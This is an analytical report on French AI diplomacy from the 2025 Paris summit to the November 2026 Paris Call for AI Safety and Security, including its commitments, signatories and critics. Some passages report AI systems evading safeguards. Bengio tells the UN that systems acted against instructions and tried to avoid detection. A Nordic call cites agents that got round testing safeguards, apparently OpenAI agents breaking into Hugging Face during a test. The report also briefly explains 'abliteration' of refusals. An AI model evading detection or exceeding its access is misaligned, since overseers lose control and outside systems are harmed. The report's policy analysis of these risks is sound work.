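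### The €109 billion and Chappaz's work as minister

Macron closed the first day with a speech to investors. He announced that companies and funds had confirmed €109 billion of private investment in France (Macron, 2025, *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle*). His main selling point was nuclear electricity. France had exported about 90 terawatt-hours the year before, so he could answer Trump's "drill, baby, drill" with "plug, baby, plug". He promised simpler rules and faster permits, and urged European companies to buy European AI. He left regulation and the public interest to the next day's session with other leaders.

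The largest item was a campus with up to one gigawatt of computing capacity, for which the Emirati fund MGX promised €50 billion. Amazon promised another €6 billion, according to the French Foreign Ministry's *L'intelligence artificielle* (2025). Chappaz named the Canadian investor Brookfield and the British company Fluidstack as other backers, and put the total at three to four gigawatts. Macron and Chappaz compared the sum with Stargate, and it was larger relative to the size of the economy. But the sum consisted of promised spending over several years.

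Arnaud Le Gall, a left-wing deputy, objected that the Emirati fund was also a partner in Stargate and asked who would control the data in such centres. Chappaz replied that France needed the computing power and should not be held back by who paid for it. Her answer makes sense as industrial policy, since a French company cannot train large models without chips. But it is a weak defence of sovereignty because, although a data centre on French soil falls under French law, its foreign owner can still decide whom to serve and at what price.

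Chappaz worked less on the diplomacy than on getting companies and public services to use AI afterwards. She worried that private firms would become more productive while the state lagged behind. She promised an AI tool for all state employees and a plan from each ministry by June 2025. She also repeated the aim of training 100,000 people by 2030, with €360 million for nine university clusters.

She promised to apply the AI Act in a way that favoured innovation, and told the deputies that the Act regulated uses and not the technology. Her description omitted the Act's duties on general-purpose models.

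### Tisné and Current AI

The commission had also proposed an international fund for public interest AI, with about €500 million a year. Tisné, who had sat on the commission, now had to create something like that fund. He argued that a few companies controlled AI's development and that scattered projects and scarce data were holding back work on problems such as cancer. More than 200 people joined his working group.

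The result was Current AI, a foundation based in Paris. Before the summit, the committee's chairman, Bruno Fuchs, said Bouverot had mentioned €2.5 billion over five years, the sum the commission had proposed. Current AI started with €400 million from governments, companies and philanthropists, less than one year of that budget. Ten governments, including those of Germany, India, Chile and Nigeria, signed a charter supporting it.

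Current AI was to fund work on less widely used languages, child protection, open safety tools, and controlled sharing of health, education and scientific data. In May 2025 the Foreign Ministry listed these fields and the starting money, but no finished tool or dataset. The foundation shows the commission's influence, because an idea from the commission's report had an institution and a budget within a year. It is less clear whether the foundation can reduce the dominance of a few large companies, since its €400 million is small beside the €50 billion promised for one data-centre campus.

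### Verdier and the governance track

Verdier, then France's digital ambassador, had earlier led the state's open data service. He complained that international AI governance had too many bodies and left out too many countries. Only seven countries took part in all the main initiatives, and 119 took part in none. His group of 70 partners mapped the existing bodies and looked for ways to coordinate them.

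Verdier worked largely through the Franco-Canadian Global Partnership on AI. Its 44 members met during the summit week, and seven more countries expressed interest in joining. The summit declaration also supported a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI, which governments had already agreed to create at the United Nations in 2024. The General Assembly set up both in August 2025. Because these plans predated the summit, Verdier can claim only to have helped them along.

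### The declaration and the two refusals

The Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025) lists 60 signatories: 58 states, the European Union and the African Union Commission. China, India, Japan and Germany were among them. The Foreign Ministry counted 64 signatories by May. Céline Calvez, a deputy from Macron's party, told the committee that more than a hundred countries had signed, but that was the number represented at the summit.

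The United States and Britain refused to sign the summit declaration. Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and attacked European regulation. The British government, by contrast, said that the text gave too little practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. Chappaz still called the summit a diplomatic success and pointed out that Britain had been closely involved in the preparations. But both countries had signed the Bletchley Declaration, and many of the most advanced models came from laboratories on their territory.

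| Subject | Bletchley, November 2023 | Paris, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic harm | A warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Dropped |
| Frontier models | Special responsibility for their developers, including safety tests | Dropped |
| Loss of control; biological and cyber misuse | Named as concerns | Dropped |
| False information | Named as a concern | Kept |
| Human rights, transparency, trustworthy AI | Included | Kept |
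| Gap between rich and poor countries | Included | Expanded into a main priority |
| AI's own energy use | Absent | Added, with an observatory at the International Energy Agency |
| Effects on work | Mentioned in passing | Added as a priority, with a network of observatories |
| Market concentration | Absent | Added |

The Paris summit statement gave safety one short paragraph. It praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits for strengthening cooperation and "noted" the voluntary commitments made there, but did not address whether the companies had kept them. The only specific risk the signatories promised to keep addressing was the threat to information integrity. Chappaz later described the text as an effort to govern the use of algorithms in sensitive fields, but it contains no such provision.

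### The critics and the organisers' reply

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American AI developer Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity". He expected extremely capable systems within a few years, possibly by 2026 or 2027, and wanted governments to give more urgent attention to security risks, economic upheaval and keeping democracies ahead of authoritarian states. Amodei has a commercial interest in how governments see powerful AI. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who had no such company to defend, also criticised the leaders in Paris for not taking the risks seriously enough. He had just led the international scientific report on AI safety commissioned at Bletchley.

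The organisers replied that earlier talks had left out most of the world and that people were already suffering harm from AI. The Foreign Ministry cited a Hong Kong company that lost $26 million in February 2024 to fraudsters using faked video. The organisers also cited forecasts that AI's energy needs would grow tenfold between 2023 and 2026, a problem nobody had raised with heads of government at Bletchley. The ministry said France had tried to widen the discussion "beyond risks".

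This is a good argument for adding subjects, but it does not explain why the French hosts dropped others. They did not need to drop any to bring in poorer countries, since Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda had all signed the Bletchley warning about catastrophic harm.

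## The Paris Call of November 2026 and the pursuit of European sovereignty

The 2025 summit declaration did not mention loss of control over AI. On 9 November 2026, Macron brought together about fifty heads of government, laboratory chiefs and researchers, at the Élysée and by video, to discuss that and similar risks. He wrote that day that AI "poses real risks to our collective security", as translated in Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities*. The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Three weeks later, the Élysée launched a European research initiative for "sovereign" AI and published a second Paris call, on industrial leadership.

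### From Evian to the Security Council

In 2026 France presided over the G7, whose leaders met at Evian in June, and over the UN Security Council in September. The Paris Call lists an AI meeting at Evian among the efforts it builds on but gives no details of what was agreed there, so it is hard to tell how much the meeting contributed to the Call.

On 14 September a French diplomatic source said the UN Security Council would probably discuss AI the following week, amid growing worry about the most advanced systems, according to Lecourrier.vn's *IA : potentielle réunion du conseil de sécurité de l'ONU la semaine prochaine* (2026). Jean-Noël Barrot chaired the session on 23 September as foreign minister. In 2023, as digital minister, he had worried that the AI Act might stop Europe from developing its own AI. He now argued that the development of AI capabilities had to keep pace with people's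 ability to understand, assess and control the risks, according to 尚 and 谭's report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (2026). He urged governments to write common rules within the UN.

France chose the speakers, and a French official gave their order in advance in The Brussels Times' *AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026). Yoshua Bengio would speak first, followed by Sam Altman of OpenAI, then Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Bengio and Amodei had both criticised the Paris summit for neglecting the dangers of advanced AI.

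Bengio told the Council that some companies' systems had acted against instructions and tried to avoid detection. He asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way of reporting them. Altman said that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they could keep them safe, and he too wanted common standards and fast incident reports. Amodei proposed an international ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and methods for states to verify what frontier models can do. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) summarises their speeches. The Paris Call later included standards, incident reports and verification, but not the weapons ban.

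The session also showed why France could not expect much more from the Council itself. Michael Kratsios, speaking for the United States, said that rapid progress was no reason to pause. Russia wanted each state to set its own controls. Both countries have a veto, which left France with the option of a voluntary text among willing governments and companies.

### The September call that France did not sign

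Norway and Finland had meanwhile started their own initiative. The President of the Republic of Finland published their text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), two days before the Council met. Leaders of twenty countries, including Germany, Spain, Canada and Kenya, signed it, as did the president of the European Commission. They pointed to recent cases in which AI systems had got round testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. The description fits a July incident, reported by the evaluator METR in August, in which OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face.

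France was not on the list. Anne Le Hénanff, by then the minister for AI, had not commented two days later, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*, which cautioned that a missing signature does not necessarily mean opposition. Macron knew of the wider effort. *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) describes him discussing AI regulation with the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, on the French islands of Saint-Pierre and Miquelon at about the time Carney agreed to join. The Paris Call cites the Norwegian and Finnish text with approval, so a disagreement over principle is unlikely. Macron may have preferred to launch an initiative in France's name.

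### Who prepared the meeting

The Paris Call does not name the advisers or envoys who drafted it. This is a change from the 2025 summit, when Bouverot and her envoys worked in public. In September 2026, French officials briefed the press anonymously on the Security Council session.

Adrien Abecassis, who became digital ambassador in August, is the most likely contributor based on his position. He is a diplomat who worked at the Élysée under Macron's predecessor, François Hollande, and later directed policy at the Paris Peace Forum, a yearly conference on international cooperation. Macron held his AI meeting on the Forum's opening day and also took part in the Forum, according to the Élysée's *9ème édition du Forum de Paris sur la Paix* (2026). The timing fits Abecassis's background, but it does not establish what he wrote or advised, or whether the idea came from the foreign ministry, Macron's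 own staff or Macron's talks with other leaders.

The outside experts are easier to identify because four of them signed the text. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists Bengio for his research organisation LawZero, Henry Papadatos for SaferAI, Nicolas Miailhe for AI Safety Connect, and Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde for Ifri, a French institute of international relations. Their signatures don't prove that they shaped the text, but at least three of the four work mainly on AI safety, unlike the members of the commission behind the 2025 summit's agenda.

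### What the signatories promised

The Call has three commitments. The first is a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. It would cover misuse in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as "risks arising from growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control", in the wording of Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could include test protocols and stress-test results. They gave a supporting role to the international network of government bodies that evaluate AI. France had set up INESIA for this kind of work.

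The second commitment concerns responsibility. Governments recognised that the law should make clear who is accountable for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders. Developers promised to disclose what their models can do and what risks they know of, and to build "fail-safe mechanisms to shut down model operations within their control", even during training and internal use. Covering these stages is important because a developer can lose control of a model, or its staff can misuse it, before any customer has access, and laws that apply only when a product goes on sale do not cover this period.

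But the words "within their control" exclude the large class of models whose weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, have been published. Anyone can download and run a copy of such a model, and the company that made it cannot switch that copy off. Users can also remove the safeguards, for example by "abliteration", which means finding and deleting the internal pattern that makes a model refuse harmful requests. The developers only "acknowledge the risk posed by the removal or circumvention of safeguards", and they want to address it "while preserving the benefits of open-weight development for research, innovation and safety purposes".

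That compromise suited several of the companies that signed. Mistral and Black Forest Labs publish open-weight models, and Hugging Face hosts them. Open weights help independent researchers, who can examine a model without asking its owner's permission, so the text is right to mention safety among the benefits. But it does not propose any measure against the risk, such as pre-release tests of how easily users can remove a model's safeguards.

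Under the third commitment, signatories would share information on serious cyber incidents, incidents in which people lose control of an AI system, and early signs of serious harm. Governments promised confidential channels through which whistleblowers could report systemic risks without fear of legal or professional retaliation. France has had a general law protecting whistleblowers since 2016 and strengthened it in 2022, so it would need to do less to keep this promise than countries without such a law. The signatories also recognised "the value of strengthening existing reporting arrangements" for incidents and agreed to explore whether a new mechanism would help.

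The Paris text is more detailed than the one France had declined to sign in September, and in several places weaker.

| Subject | Call for Control, 21 September | Paris Call, 9 November |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Mandatory | Compliance with standards that national authorities set or recognise |
| Independent evaluation | With enough access to assess the risks | Where appropriate and proportionate to the risk |
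| Serious incidents | Shared reporting | Stronger existing arrangements; a new mechanism only to be explored |
| International institution | To be explored, with the ability to set standards and enable verification | None proposed |
| Shutting models down | Absent | Promised for models within the developer's control |
| Whistleblowers | Absent | Confidential channels |
| Companies among the signatories | None | Nine or ten |

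The last row probably explains much of the rest. The September signatories were asking companies to act, while in Paris the companies were making the promises themselves and had reason to negotiate every qualification.

### Who signed

The published lists of signatories differ. On the day of the declaration, Canada listed six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia). *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the same numbers. The Dutch government's list, published the next morning, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but leaves out Sakana AI. The Canadian notice explains most of the difference, since it describes the declaration as open to new signatures and still being updated. Sakana AI's absence from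 the Dutch list may be an oversight.

The wording also differed slightly between versions. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch version describe an urgent need for results in transparency, incident reporting, risk management "and verification". The Canadian version lacks the words "and verification".

Britain's signature is a gain for Macron because Britain had refused to sign the 2025 summit declaration. After the November meeting, the British government wanted to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026).

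The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussion. No Chinese developer appears on the lists, which especially weakens the passage on open weights, since Chinese companies publish many of the most capable open-weight models. Germany and the European Commission had backed the September text but were missing from the November lists. Macron exaggerated when he wrote that he had obtained commitments "from everyone" on his three priorities, since the American government took part in the meeting but did not sign.

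### The complaint that the Call lacks teeth

CeSIA, a French research and advocacy group on AI safety, said that the Call was too weak. Stanciuc's article notes the lack of shared risk limits. Such a limit might require every developer to stop when its AI reached a certain level of ability, for instance in designing pathogens, until it could show that its safeguards worked. In September 2025, CeSIA had helped to launch an international appeal for governments to agree on such "red lines" by the end of 2026.

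The text supports the group's view. It sets no deadline for the common framework, includes no penalties, and creates no body to check whether companies keep their commitments. In his message on the day of the meeting, Macron relied on goodwill, promising safety "guaranteed by everyone's commitment". France's own record gives some reason to doubt this, since the 2025 summit declaration did not address whether companies had kept their Seoul promises.

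One can reasonably defend the Call as a supplement to the AI Act, an enforceable law the European Union already has. The Call extends some of the Act's expectations to countries outside the Union and adds shutdown mechanisms and a public repository of tests. But on this reading, its value depends on France supporting firm enforcement in Brussels, and France spent much of 2023 and 2025 asking for lighter or later rules.

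The Call is also hard to reconcile with France's 2023 argument for regulating only the uses of AI, because it places duties on developers of frontier models regardless of how the models are used. But France's preference for voluntary commitments over binding ones has hardly changed.

### Sovereignty from 2025 to 2026

France's renewed attention to AI safety did not slow its work on sovereignty. In June 2025 Macron publicly backed Mistral's plan for a French data centre with 18,000 advanced chips from the American company Nvidia. In September ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, invested €1.3 billion in Mistral and became its largest shareholder. The Franco-German summit on digital sovereignty followed in November. In January 2026 the government decided that state services would replace American video-conferencing software with a French public tool, Visio, by 2027. These measures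 differ a good deal in how much independence they provide, since the switch to Visio removes an American supplier but Mistral still depends on one for its data centre's chips.

On 2 December 2026 Macron hosted a "Tech Creators" summit, and the Élysée announced the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) the same day. It described EFAI as a historic public-private initiative to advance European research in sovereign AI. The starting sum was reportedly over €1 billion, roughly what the French state budgeted for the whole second phase of its national strategy, and EFAI was also promised computing time. Research funding addresses a real weakness, because Europe can buy chips and still depend on methods that American and Chinese laboratories no longer publish.

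The same evening, the Élysée released its *Paris call for European technological and industrial leaders* (2026), on leadership and competitiveness. Eight European groups agreed in Paris to work together to "win the AI race", in the words of Euronews' headline (*Eight European groups agree in Paris to collaborate*, 2026).

### Whether safety and sovereignty conflict

The two aims support each other in some respects. A government that wants to evaluate frontier models needs computing power, access to the models and researchers who understand them. Under the Paris Call, access for outside evaluators depends partly on "existing practices and arrangements", which the developers largely control. With strong laboratories of its own, Europe would have the expertise to question what American companies disclose, and more bargaining power. The Call also leaves it to national authorities to set or recognise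 safety standards, so it takes no power from the French state.

The aims conflict over speed. A government trying to win a race has a reason to exempt its own companies from anything that slows them down, and France's resistance to binding rules for foundation models in 2023 is a precedent. The conflict does not arise in the November and December texts because the Paris Call does not require anyone to stop or delay anything. Its stated ambition is to lay the foundations for "safe adoption". If the common framework ever includes a limit that a European model fails to meet, the Élysée will have to choose between the aims, and neither text indicates which would come first.

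Macron's successor will probably make that choice, since Macron cannot stand in the presidential election of spring 2027. The Paris Call is not a treaty, so the next president could abandon it without asking parliament. It is not clear which parts of Macron's AI policy the candidates would keep. Sovereignty has broader support than safety, judging by left-wing deputies' complaints in the Assemblée nationale about foreign money and cloud services. Mistral's closeness to Macron may be harder to carry over to a new president, as suggested by a question its chief executive faced in November about a Le Pen presidency. Safety has less support among French parties, and much of the present effort depends on Macron's personal dealings with leaders such as Carney.
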